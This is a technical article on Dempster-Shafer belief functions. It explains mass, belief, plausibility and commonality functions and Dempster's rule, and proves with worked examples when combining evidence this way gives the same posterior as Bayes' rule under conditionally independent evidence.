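# When Dempster-Shafer belief functions give the same posterior as Bayes' rule under conditionally independent evidence

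## Belief functions, Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule

Dempster-Shafer theory, or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for reasoning from uncertain evidence. It represents each item of evidence by assigning numbers to sets of hypotheses, and it combines the items with Dempster's rule. Bayesian probability theory serves the same purpose but starts from a prior probability for each hypothesis, assigned before the evidence is considered. It multiplies this prior by the hypothesis's likelihoods. Each likelihood is the probability of an item of evidence if that hypothesis were true. The products, rescaled to sum to 1, form the posterior.

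Dempster-Shafer theory and Bayesian theory each have a procedure for combining independent items of evidence. Given the same items, the two procedures sometimes give the same answer and sometimes don't. Much depends on how one translates an item of evidence from one theory into the other.

### Origins

The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s. He started from R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" argument, which Fisher claimed gave posterior probabilities for an unknown quantity without assuming any prior. Fisher's method could not handle discrete data, not even a series of yes-or-no observations, and Dempster wanted to extend it to that case, as he recalled in *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective* (2010). The extension worked, but it gave an upper and a lower probability instead of the single probability Fisher had wanted.

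*Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) introduced the general construction. It starts with an ordinary probability distribution on one space and a mapping that sends each point of that space to a set of points in a second space. Because that set may contain several points, the mapping doesn't determine how the original point's probability is distributed among them. The lower and upper probabilities of an event in the second space are the smallest and largest amounts of probability that could fall in it. The paper also gave a rule for combining independent sources of information.

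Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course at Harvard in the spring of 1971 and turned this statistical device into a general theory of evidence. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), Shafer interpreted the lower probabilities as degrees of belief, made the combination rule fundamental, and stopped treating the numbers as bounds on a set of Bayesian probabilities. In *Constructive Probability*, he proposed breaking a complicated body of evidence into independent components, judging each alone, and combining the judgements with a formal rule. The computer scientist Jeffrey Barnett named the theory after both men in 1981, according to the foreword of Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007).

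### Representing one item of evidence

For a question with exactly one right answer, the *frame of discernment*, or frame, is a set Θ of mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses about that answer. The frame reflects what the person who draws it up knows. *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) gives the example of a patient's state of health, where the frame might list only the diseases that medicine recognises at the time.

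Denœux's main example is a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20% of the time, reports having seen a man. If he was sober, the murderer is Peter or John, and if he was drunk, his report is uninformative. The detective therefore puts 0.8 on the set {Peter, John} and 0.2 on the whole frame, {Peter, John, Mary}. An ordinary probability distribution over the suspects would have to divide the 0.8 between Peter and John. The belief function leaves it undivided because nothing in the testimony favours one man over the other.

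These numbers form a *mass function* m, which assigns non-negative masses summing to 1 to the non-empty subsets of the frame. The mass m(A) is support for A and for nothing more specific. A subset with positive mass is a *focal element*. Denœux, following Shafer, uses two games of chance to explain how this differs from Bayesian probability. A Bayesian compares the evidence to a game in which chance picks the truth, as if the murderer were drawn by lot. In the belief-function game, chance picks the *meaning* of the evidence (sober or drunk), while the murderer's identity is fixed.

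Two quantities summarise what a mass function implies about a set A. The *belief* in A is the total mass on subsets of A, and the *plausibility* of A is the total mass on sets that overlap A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊆ A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B with B ∩ A ≠ ∅

Belief, Bel(A), measures how far the evidence implies A, and plausibility, Pl(A), measures how far the evidence does not contradict A. So Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A), and Bel(A) never exceeds Pl(A). In the murder example, Bel({Peter, John}) = 0.8 and Pl({Peter, John}) = 1, while Bel({Mary}) = 0 and Pl({Mary}) = 0.2. Bel({John}) is also 0, because no mass is assigned to {John} alone, but Pl({John}) = 1.

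The *singleton plausibility*, also called the contour function, is the plausibility of a single hypothesis, pl(θ) = Pl({θ}). Most of the comparison with Bayes' rule uses it.

A further quantity has little intuitive appeal but makes the algebra easy. The *commonality* of A is the total mass on sets that contain A:

Q(A) = Σ m(B) over all B ⊇ A

Yager and Liu repeat Shafer's interpretation of Q(A) as the belief still free to move to any element of A. In the murder case, Q({John, Mary}) = 0.2, because only the mass on the whole frame could go to either of them. For a single hypothesis, commonality equals plausibility, Q({θ}) = pl(θ), because a set overlaps {θ} exactly when it contains θ.

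An abstract frame Θ = {a, b, c} is handier for calculation. Let m₁ put 0.5 on {a}, 0.25 on {a,b} and 0.25 on Θ. The other functions follow by addition:

| Subset A | m₁(A) | Bel₁(A) | Pl₁(A) | Q₁(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| {a,b} | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {a,c} | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| {b,c} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
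| Θ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Any one of the four columns determines the other three, so "belief function" can refer to all four. The singleton plausibilities alone usually do not determine the rest. Here they sum to 1.75, so they are not a probability distribution.

Three special kinds of belief function come up constantly.

A *Bayesian belief function* has all its mass on single hypotheses, say 0.2 on {a}, 0.5 on {b} and 0.3 on {c}. Belief and plausibility are then equal for every set (both are 0.7 for {a,b}), and the function is an ordinary probability distribution. A Bayesian prior can therefore be used as a belief function without conversion.

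A *consonant belief function* has nested focal elements. The function m₁ is consonant because {a} lies inside {a,b}, which lies inside Θ. The plausibility of a set under a consonant function is the largest singleton plausibility among its members, so Pl₁({b,c}) is the larger of 0.5 and 0.25. The singleton plausibilities of a consonant function also determine all its masses. In descending order, those of m₁ are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the differences between successive values give masses of 1 − 0.5 on {a} and 0.5 − 0.25 on {a,b}. The last value, 0.25, is the mass on Θ.

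A *simple support function* has mass s on one set and 1 − s on the whole frame Θ. The drunk witness's report gives one with s = 0.8. Shafer's *Two Theories of Probability* (1981) uses the example of his own house, which an elderly neighbour hesitantly said had once been the office of a small quarry. Shafer gave this claim a degree of belief of 0.2 and its denial 0, because he had no evidence against the claim. A Bayesian who gave the claim a probability of 0.2 would have to give its denial 0.8. When s = 0, all the mass is on Θ and the function is *vacuous*, which means it represents evidence that has no bearing on the question.

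### Dempster's rule

The detective also finds a blond hair at the murder scene. John and Mary are blond, and Peter is not. The hair is evidence against Peter only if someone had cleaned the room before the crime, and the detective gives this a probability of 0.6. A simple support function represents this second piece of evidence. It assigns mass 0.6 to {John, Mary} and 0.4 to the whole frame.

There are now four cases. If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the murderer belongs to both {Peter, John} and {John, Mary}, so it is John. If the two circumstances are independent, this case has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the witness was sober and the room was dirty, 0.32 goes to {Peter, John}. If the witness was drunk and the room was clean, 0.12 goes to {John, Mary}. The remaining 0.08, for a drunk witness and a dirty room, stays on the frame. The combined belief in John is therefore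 0.48, although neither item of evidence singled him out on its own.

If only Mary were blond, a sober witness and a clean room would together imply that the murderer is both Mary and one of the two men, which is impossible. The detective would therefore discard that case's mass of 0.48 and divide the remaining masses by 0.52. This gives about 0.23 to Mary, 0.62 to {Peter, John} and 0.15 to the whole frame.

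Dempster's rule is this procedure for any two mass functions. Multiply the masses pair by pair, give each product to the intersection of the two sets, discard what falls on the empty set, and rescale. For non-empty A,

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = K · Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A

where K = 1/(1 − κ) and

κ = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅.

The number κ is the *degree of conflict*. If κ = 1, the two items contradict each other completely and the rule is undefined. The rule assumes that the items are independent, which Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, explains as meaning that their uncertainties are distinct.

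The next example combines m₁ from the table above with a simple support function m₂ that assigns 0.5 to {b,c} and 0.5 to Θ. The first item of evidence supports a, and the second is evidence against it. Each cell below shows the intersection of the two sets and the product of their masses.

| | m₂({b,c}) = 0.5 | m₂(Θ) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| m₁({a}) = 0.5 | ∅, 0.25 | {a}, 0.25 |
| m₁({a,b}) = 0.25 | {b}, 0.125 | {a,b}, 0.125 |
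| m₁(Θ) = 0.25 | {b,c}, 0.125 | Θ, 0.125 |

The conflict is κ = 0.25, so K = 1/0.75 = 4/3. After rescaling, {a} has mass 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, while {b}, {a,b}, {b,c} and Θ have 1/6 each. Belief and plausibility are 1/3 and 2/3 for a, 1/6 and 2/3 for b, and 0 and 1/3 for c. The belief in b is positive although neither m₁ nor m₂ assigns mass to {b}. Both m₁ and m₂ are consonant, but their combination is not, since {a} and {b} are disjoint, so combining consonant belief functions does not always give a consonant one.

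The formula also implies that combining a belief function with a vacuous one leaves it unchanged. If either function is Bayesian, the result is Bayesian too, because the intersection of a single hypothesis with any set is either that hypothesis or the empty set.

### Conditioning as a special case

Sometimes an item of evidence establishes for certain that the truth lies in a set B. Its mass function has m(B) = 1. Combining it with another function cuts every focal element down to the part inside B, throws away those with no such part, and rescales by 1/Pl(B). The plausibilities become

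Pl(A | B) = Pl(A ∩ B) / Pl(B).

If the original function is Bayesian, Pl is a probability distribution and this is the usual formula for conditional probability. For example, if a, b and c have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, learning that the truth is in {b,c} raises the probability of b to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and that of c to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The same operation applies to functions that are not Bayesian. Conditioning m₁ on {b,c} removes the 0.5 on {a}, moves the 0.25 on {a,b} to {b}, and moves the 0.25 on Θ to {b,c}. After rescaling, {b} and {b,c} each have mass 0.5.

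Dempster had shown that his combination rule includes conditioning as a special case, and Shafer's 1976 book also presented conditioning this way. Someone with a full joint probability distribution over hypotheses and possible observations can therefore take the hypotheses and observations together as the frame, condition on what was observed, and get the Bayesian posterior. Dempster accordingly describes Bayesian models as a special type of Dempster-Shafer model that needs the strong assumption of a joint prior over all variables. But this approach does not use the theory's distinctive feature, which is that each item of evidence enters as its own belief function about the hypotheses. Whether the posteriors still match when the items enter separately is a harder question, which the next property of the rule makes tractable.

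### Commonalities multiply

Masses combine through a sum over intersections, which quickly becomes unwieldy. Commonalities combine by plain multiplication. Write Q₁₂ for the commonality function of m₁ ⊕ m₂. For every non-empty set A,

Q₁₂(A) = K · Q₁(A) · Q₂(A).

The proof takes a few lines. By definition Q₁₂(A) is the sum of the combined masses on all sets that contain A. Each combined mass is K times a sum of products m₁(B) m₂(C), so altogether

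Q₁₂(A) = K · Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C ⊇ A.

An intersection B ∩ C contains A exactly when B contains A and C contains A. The condition on the pair thus splits into one condition on B and another on C, and the double sum factors:

Q₁₂(A) = K · [Σ m₁(B) over B ⊇ A] · [Σ m₂(C) over C ⊇ A] = K · Q₁(A) · Q₂(A). ∎

For a set with one member, commonality is singleton plausibility, so

pl₁₂(θ) = K · pl₁(θ) · pl₂(θ).

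The worked example bears this out:

| Hypothesis | pl₁ | pl₂ | Product | Product × 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| c | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1/3 |

The last column matches the plausibilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 that come from adding up the combined masses.

One can also find K from the commonalities alone. For any mass function, the sum of the commonalities of all sets with an odd number of members, minus the sum for all non-empty sets with an even number, is 1. For the products Q₁(A)Q₂(A) in the example, the single hypotheses add 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25, the pairs subtract 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.25, and Θ adds 0.125. The total is 0.75, so K must be 4/3. Commonalities therefore matter only up to a constant factor. Doubling them all, for example, would change only K.

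With n items of evidence, the commonality of the combination is K · Q₁(A) · … · Qₙ(A). Because multiplication is commutative and associative, the items can be combined in any order or grouping. A frame with 20 hypotheses has over a million subsets, and a full combination may involve all of them, but computing the singleton plausibilities of the result up to scale takes only 20 products. Denœux points out that these are enough to identify the most plausible hypothesis.

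The product form holds for commonalities and singleton plausibilities, but not for beliefs or the plausibilities of larger sets. In the example, Bel₁({a}) = 0.5 and Bel₂({a}) = 0, so their product is 0, but the combined belief in a is 1/3. Both items of evidence give {a,b} a plausibility of 1, so multiplying and rescaling by K would give 4/3, but a plausibility cannot exceed 1. Comparing Dempster's rule with Bayes' rule in terms of beliefs therefore obscures the product form they share.

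### Bayes' rule and conditional independence

For two items of evidence e₁ and e₂, Bayes' theorem makes the posterior probability of θ proportional to P(θ) · P(e₁, e₂ | θ). The second factor is the probability of getting both items together if θ is true. The items are *conditionally independent* when, for every θ in the frame,

P(e₁, e₂ | θ) = P(e₁ | θ) · P(e₂ | θ).

The joint probability then breaks into separate likelihoods, and for n items

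P(θ | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(e₁ | θ) · … · P(eₙ | θ).

Dividing by the sum of the right-hand side over all hypotheses turns the products into probabilities.

Conditional independence differs from independence in the ordinary, unconditional sense, P(e₁, e₂) = P(e₁) · P(e₂), and neither implies the other.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads 90% of the time, or towards tails, landing heads 10% of the time. The tosses are conditionally independent given the bias, but they are far from independent for someone who doesn't know it. The probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A head on the first toss is evidence about the bias, so it raises the probability of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.82. The product form of Bayes' rule is still correct here, and after two heads it gives a probability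 of 0.405/0.41, or about 0.99, that the coin is biased towards heads.

Conversely, evidence can be unconditionally independent but dependent given the hypothesis. Suppose two fair coins are tossed separately, and the hypothesis is that they landed the same way up. Under the hypothesis, either toss determines the other, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 rather than 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Each head is equally probable whether or not the coins match, so multiplying the separate likelihoods would wrongly leave the hypothesis at its prior probability of 1/2. Two heads prove that the coins match, so the correct posterior is 1.

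The Bayesian product requires independence under each single hypothesis, which does not imply independence under a group of hypotheses. In the biased coin example, the tosses are independent given either bias, but dependent given only that the coin has one of the two biases.

Like Dempster's rule, the Bayesian calculation multiplies one number per item of evidence for each hypothesis, then rescales the results. In both, the numbers for a given item matter only up to a constant factor and need not sum to 1 across the hypotheses. The Bayesian formula also includes a factor for the prior. A prior is itself a Bayesian belief function, so Dempster's rule can combine it with m₁ and m₂. The result is another Bayesian belief function, which is a probability distribution and can be compared directly with the Bayesian posterior. Whether the two distributions are equal depends on how each item's singleton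 plausibilities, such as the 1, 1/2 and 1/4 of m₁, relate to its likelihoods.

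## The exact condition for agreement when there is a prior

Suppose there is a Bayesian prior p on the frame Θ and n items of evidence, e₁, …, eₙ. Each eᵢ has a mass function mᵢ with singleton plausibilities plᵢ(θ). Dempster's rule combines the prior and the n mass functions into the probability distribution p ⊕ m₁ ⊕ … ⊕ mₙ. Whether this distribution equals the Bayesian posterior depends only on the singleton plausibilities and the likelihoods.

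### The agreement theorem

The theorem has two parts.

(i) If the product p(θ) · pl₁(θ) · … · plₙ(θ) is positive for at least one hypothesis θ, then p ⊕ m₁ ⊕ … ⊕ mₙ is the probability distribution proportional to that product.

(ii) If p(θ) > 0 for every θ, this distribution equals the Bayesian posterior exactly when there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every θ,

pl₁(θ) · … · plₙ(θ) = c · P(e₁, …, eₙ | θ).

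The proof of (i) uses commonalities. All the mass of p lies on single hypotheses, so its commonality is p(θ) for {θ} and 0 for any set with two or more members. Commonalities multiply under Dempster's rule, so the combination has commonality K · p(θ) · pl₁(θ) · … · plₙ(θ) for {θ} and 0 for every larger set. A set's commonality includes its own mass, so no larger set has any mass. The mass on each {θ} is therefore equal to its commonality, and K is the number that makes these masses sum to 1. ∎

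For (ii), write L(θ) for the joint likelihood P(e₁, …, eₙ | θ) and R(θ) for the product of the singleton plausibilities. Dempster's rule gives p(θ)R(θ)/S and Bayes' rule gives p(θ)L(θ)/T, where S and T are the sums of the numerators over all hypotheses. If the two are equal for every θ, dividing both by p(θ) gives R(θ) = (S/T) · L(θ), so the condition holds with c = S/T. Conversely, if R(θ) = c · L(θ), then c appears in every numerator and also in S, so it cancels. ∎

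The prior has to be positive only for the division by p(θ). A hypothesis with prior 0 has posterior 0 under both rules, so the condition has to hold only for hypotheses with a positive prior. If the evidence excludes all of those, Dempster's rule is undefined, as Halpern and Pucella note in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. Bayes' rule is also undefined, because it would divide by 0.

The prior does not appear in the condition. An encoding that gives the Bayesian posterior for one positive prior therefore gives it for every positive prior, so two people with different positive priors can use the same mass functions.

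For a single item of evidence, the condition for agreement is that its singleton plausibilities are proportional to its likelihoods, which is called *likelihood encoding*. For several conditionally independent items, it is enough to encode each one this way. If plᵢ(θ) = cᵢ · P(eᵢ | θ) for each i, the product of the plausibilities is c₁ · … · cₙ times the product of the likelihoods, and conditional independence makes the product of the likelihoods equal to the joint likelihood. Without conditional independence, the two generally differ, and encoding the items one by one can give the wrong posterior.

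Likelihood encoding of every item is sufficient for the final posterior to match Bayes' rule, but it is not necessary, because that posterior depends only on the product. For example, exchanging the mass functions of e₁ and e₂ leaves the final posterior correct, but the posterior after e₁ alone would usually be wrong. Matching Bayes' rule after every item requires likelihood encoding of each one, at least as long as the earlier items have not ruled out any hypothesis.

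### A worked example

Let the frame be {a, b, c}, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are two items of evidence, conditionally independent, with these likelihoods:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of e₁ | Likelihood of e₂ | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 5/9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 3/9 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.024 | 1/9 |

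The products sum to 0.216, and dividing by this sum gives the posterior.

The mass functions m₁ and m₂ from the earlier example of Dempster's rule encode these two items. The singleton plausibilities of m₁ are the likelihoods of e₁ multiplied by 5/4, and those of m₂ are the likelihoods of e₂ multiplied by 5/3. The theorem gives:

| Hypothesis | Prior | pl₁ | pl₂ | Product | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
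| a | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5/9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 3/9 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 1/9 |

Each product here is 25/12 times the corresponding product in the Bayesian table, because 5/4 × 5/3 = 25/12. Rescaling removes the factor.

Combining the masses directly, one item of evidence at a time, gives the same result. The prior is combined with m₁ first. The focal elements of m₁ are {a}, {a,b} and Θ. Hypothesis a belongs to all three, so it keeps its 0.5. Hypothesis b belongs only to {a,b} and Θ, which have mass 0.5 between them, so it keeps 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Hypothesis c belongs only to Θ, so it keeps 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The remaining 0.3 goes to the empty set. Dividing by 0.7 gives 5/7, 3/14 and 1/14, which is also the Bayesian posterior after e₁. Combining this with m₂ halves the number for a and leaves the other two unchanged, giving 5/14, 3/14 and 1/14, which rescale to 5/9,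 3/9 and 1/9.

### Different masses, same posterior

Many other mass functions could replace m₁ without changing the posterior. For example, we can divide the likelihoods of e₁ by their sum, 1.4, and assign the results to single hypotheses: 4/7 to {a}, 2/7 to {b} and 1/7 to {c}. Combining these masses with the prior and m₂ gives the products 1/7, 0.6/7 and 0.2/7. These are still in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1, so the posterior is the same.

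Another option keeps the singleton plausibilities of m₁ but not its nested focal elements:

| Subset | m₁ | Non-nested version | Normalised likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 0.375 | 4/7 |
| {b} | 0 | 0 | 2/7 |
| {c} | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |
| {a,b} | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| {a,c} | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Θ | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| *Plausibility of a, b, c* | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 |

No plausibility can exceed 1, so the likelihoods of e₁ can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1/0.8. There is also a lower limit. Each focal element adds its mass once for every hypothesis it contains, so the singleton plausibilities sum to the average size of the focal elements, weighted by mass. That average is at least 1, so the scaling factor must be at least 1/1.4. At this lower limit, every focal element has exactly one member, and the only possible encoding is the one with normalised likelihoods.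 At the upper limit, the plausibility of a is 1 and every focal element contains a, but this doesn't fully determine the encoding. Denœux gets a unique, consonant encoding only by adding a principle of least commitment to the requirement of compatibility with Bayes' rule.

The degree of conflict also differs, from 0.3 when combining the prior with m₁ to 0.6 when combining it with the normalised likelihoods. The conflict between a prior and an item of evidence therefore depends partly on the choice of encoding, so a high value need not mean that the evidence was surprising.

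Different pooled mass functions can also give the same posterior. *Deriving And Combining Continuous Possibility Functions in the Framework of Evidential Reasoning* compares Dempster's rule for combining consonant functions with a method that multiplies the singleton plausibilities, rescales them so that the largest is 1, and builds a new consonant function from the result. The two methods usually give different masses, but their singleton plausibilities are proportional. For m₁ and m₂, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which rescale to 1, 1 and 0.5. The consonant function with these plausibilities has 0.5 on {a,b} and 0.5 on Θ, whereas m₁ ⊕ m₂ has five focal elements. Combined with the prior, both give the posterior 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

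### Conditioning on a set

Bayesian conditioning, a special case of Dempster's rule, also follows from the theorem. If the evidence puts all its mass on one set B, the singleton plausibilities are 1 inside B and 0 outside it. These are the likelihoods of an observation that is certain if the truth lies in B and impossible otherwise.

The statistician Paul Black works through a case of this in *Is Shafer General Bayes?* The prior is 0.5 on a and 0.25 each on b and c. The evidence establishes that the truth is a or b, so all its mass goes on {a,b}. Both rules give 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b. Black notes that any function with equal masses on {a} and {b}, and the remainder on {a,b}, gives the same result.

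This follows from the theorem. If {a} and {b} each have mass x, then {a,b} has mass 1 − 2x, and a and b both have plausibility 1 − x, so the plausibilities (1 − x, 1 − x, 0) are proportional to (1, 1, 0). With x = 0.3, for example, the products are 0.35 and 0.175, which again normalize to 2/3 and 1/3.

Black then says that the important requirement is equal mass on all sets of the same size, and that this covers the cases in which the two rules agree without further assumptions. Equal masses are necessary for a set of two hypotheses, but not for larger sets. For example, if the evidence rules out every hypothesis except x, y and z, and puts 0.5 on {x} and 0.5 on {y,z}, the masses on {x} and {y} differ, but all three hypotheses have plausibility 0.5, so the prior ratios do not change. More importantly, Black leaves out evidence that is supposed to change the prior ratios, as most evidence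 does. m₁ changes them, and it agrees with Bayes' rule when e₁ has the likelihoods 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) relies on a similar restriction when it states that a Bayesian has to represent new evidence as a proposition known to be true, while Dempster's rule also accepts uncertain evidence. This is correct if the frame includes the possible observations, so that the Bayesian can condition on e₁. On the hypotheses alone, however, this multiplies their probabilities by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and no set of hypotheses becomes certain.

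### From masses to likelihoods

The simplest version of the theorem has two hypotheses, H and not-H. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* derives it from the updating rule of PROSPECTOR, an early expert system for mineral exploration, which assumed conditional independence and multiplied likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio λ in favour of H corresponds to a Bayesian belief function that puts λ/(1 + λ) on H and the rest on not-H. For example, ratios of 4 and 3 become beliefs of 0.8 and 0.75 in H. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05) = 12/13, which corresponds to a ratio of 4 × 3 = 12.

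The computer scientist Judea Pearl treated any number of hypotheses. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, started from the masses instead of the likelihoods. Given any mass function m for an item of evidence e, define

λ(θ) = P(e | θ) = Σ m(A) over all A containing θ.

The right-hand side is the singleton plausibility of θ. For any belief function and any prior, using λ as the likelihood in Bayes' rule gives the same posterior as combining the prior with m by Dempster's rule. If m₁ and m₂ give λ₁ and λ₂, then combining m₁ and m₂ gives the product λ₁λ₂, up to a constant. Pearl noted in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, in their comments on the paper, traced the formula's history before 1990.

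For a simple support function with mass s on a set B, the formula gives a likelihood of 1 inside B and 1 − s outside, so the likelihood ratio in favour of B is 1/(1 − s). The hesitant neighbour's word, which gave Shafer a degree of belief of 0.2, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. By Bayes' rule, this raises a prior probability of 0.5 to about 0.56 and a prior of 0.1 to about 0.12.

Pearl thought that people often talk this way. A person who says "I think B is true but I am only 20% sure" expects the listener to become more confident in B, even if the listener already thought B more than 20% probable, because the percentage specifies how to change a probability. Belief functions represent such statements directly, and Pearl suggested using them to translate what people say into likelihoods.

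Pearl's formula works for any one observation, but it does not guarantee that a scheme for encoding all the possible observations is Bayesian. Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, consider an experiment with two possible outcomes and three hypotheses. One outcome is encoded as (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and the other as (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Each encoding matches some set of likelihoods, but no single set produces both.

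Their proof solves a system of equations, but a shorter argument also works. With equal priors, the probability of the first hypothesis falls from 1/3 to 1/4 whichever outcome occurs. This cannot happen under Bayes' rule, because the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, must equal the prior. In general, it must be possible to multiply each outcome's encoding by its own positive constant so that, for every hypothesis, the results sum to 1 over the outcomes. Anyone who wants to agree with Bayes' rule whatever happens has to check this before the experiment.

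### Belief as evidence and belief as generalised probability

The theorem relies on a particular interpretation of belief functions. Halpern and Fagin distinguished two interpretations in *Two Views of Belief* (1990; journal version 1992). In the first, a belief function is a generalised probability, and Bel(A) and Pl(A) are bounds on the probability of A. In the second, it represents evidence, which they understand as a function that turns a prior into a posterior. They argue that it makes sense to update a generalised probability on new information, but that Dempster's rule makes sense only for belief functions that represent evidence. In their view, many of the problems critics had found with belief functions came from confusing the two interpretations.

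The difference is visible in m₁, which gives c a plausibility of 0.25. As a generalised probability, this would mean that the probability of c is at most 0.25. But if someone with the prior (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) combines it with m₁, the result is (2/7, 1/7, 4/7). The probability of c is about 0.57, and that of a is about 0.29 even though Bel₁({a}) = 0.5. This is not an error, because the prior favoured c over a by 8 to 1 and the evidence favours a over c by only 4 to 1.

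The two interpretations also lead to different ways of conditioning. Suppose we learn that the truth is in {a,c}. Under Dempster's rule, the 0.25 that m₁ had on {a,b} moves to {a}, and the plausibility of c stays at 0.25. Fagin and Halpern, in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, instead condition every probability distribution within the bounds and take the lowest and highest results as the new bounds. One distribution within the original bounds has 0.5 on a and 0.25 each on b and c. Conditioning it on {a,c} gives c a probability of 1/3, which is the new upper bound. If the belief function is Bayesian, only one distribution lies within the bounds, and both methods give the ordinary conditional probability.

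Halpern and Pucella build on the evidence interpretation and define the *weight of evidence* for a hypothesis as its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses. This is the encoding with normalised likelihoods. They cite Halpern and Fagin's theorem that combining a prior with these weights by Dempster's rule gives the Bayesian posterior. For conditionally independent observations, combining the separate weights gives the weight of the whole sequence.

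Halpern and Pucella give the example of a coin that is either fair or double-headed. After 20 heads in a row, the likelihood ratio in favour of the double-headed coin is 2²⁰, or about a million to one, and the weight of evidence for it is almost 1. But if the coin came from a barrel containing a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, the probability that it is double-headed is still only about 0.1%. Halpern and Pucella therefore warn against treating the weights as probabilities, even though they sum to 1. A weight equals a posterior probability only if the prior was uniform or happened to have the same effect as a uniform prior.

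### Are normalised likelihoods necessary?

Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) state a stronger form of the result in *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*. They say that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule agree if and only if one uses the prior once and combines it with the normalised likelihoods of each observation. Their example is a Covid-19 test that is positive for 90% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people, in a population where 10% are infected. The normalised likelihoods of a positive result are 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.818 and 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.182. Combining them with the prior gives a probability of infection of 1/3, the same as Bayes' rule.

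The "only if" holds for a single item when all its mass is on single hypotheses, but not for belief functions in general. For example, a positive result could instead have mass 7/9 on infection and 2/9 on the whole frame. The plausibilities are then 1 and 2/9, in the same ratio as 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying them by the prior gives 0.1 and 0.2, so the probability of infection is again 1/3. Agreement requires the right ratios between singleton plausibilities, and normalised likelihoods are one way to get them.

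Xu and colleagues also write that nobody had shown how to establish the equivalence until 2023, when *Likelihood Analysis of Imperfect Data*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, gave a proof. But Pearl's derivation and Halpern and Fagin's theorem are about three decades older. Xu and colleagues do add an emphasis on using the prior only once, because combining several items of evidence that each include the prior counts it several times.

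They present Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule as special cases of the *evidential reasoning rule*, which Yang and Xu introduced in 2013. Both treat every item of evidence as fully reliable. The evidential reasoning rule also accounts for reliability, and it multiplies the probabilities each item assigns by a weight between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule corresponds to a weight of 1, and Bayes' rule also requires the items to be a prior and normalised likelihoods. A later extension, *maximum likelihood evidential reasoning*, allows the items to depend on one another and reduces to each of the simpler rules under stated conditions.

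Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, concluded that Dempster's rule is not generally suitable for combining prior beliefs with observational evidence, or for combining independent observations. The theorem is compatible with that conclusion because it covers only priors that are complete probability distributions, and it guarantees the Bayesian answer only if the product of the plausibilities matches the joint likelihood.

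### Pearl's objection

If a likelihood function can always replace a belief function, why use belief functions at all? Pearl accepted that belief functions contain more information, since quite different mass functions can have the same singleton plausibilities. But combining a belief function with a prior removes that extra information. When other researchers replied to the paper, Pearl complained that none of them had explained what would be lost by converting every belief function into a likelihood function.

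When there is a prior, the theorem supports Pearl. Each item of evidence affects the posterior only through the plausibility it gives each single hypothesis. How it divides its mass among larger sets has no further effect, so the three encodings of e₁ in the table above are interchangeable. Pooling the evidence before bringing in the prior does not change this, because the singleton plausibilities of the pooled function are the products of the separate ones.

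Without a prior, the two encodings no longer give the same result, even though their likelihoods are the same. Combining m₁ with m₂ leaves belief below plausibility (1/3 and 2/3 for a). Replacing m₁ with the normalised likelihoods of e₁ gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for a, b and c, as Bayes' rule would with a uniform prior, although no prior was specified. The likelihoods imply that the evidence supports a and b equally, and each twice as much as c, but they do not determine the belief of 1/3 in a, which depends on the set-valued masses.

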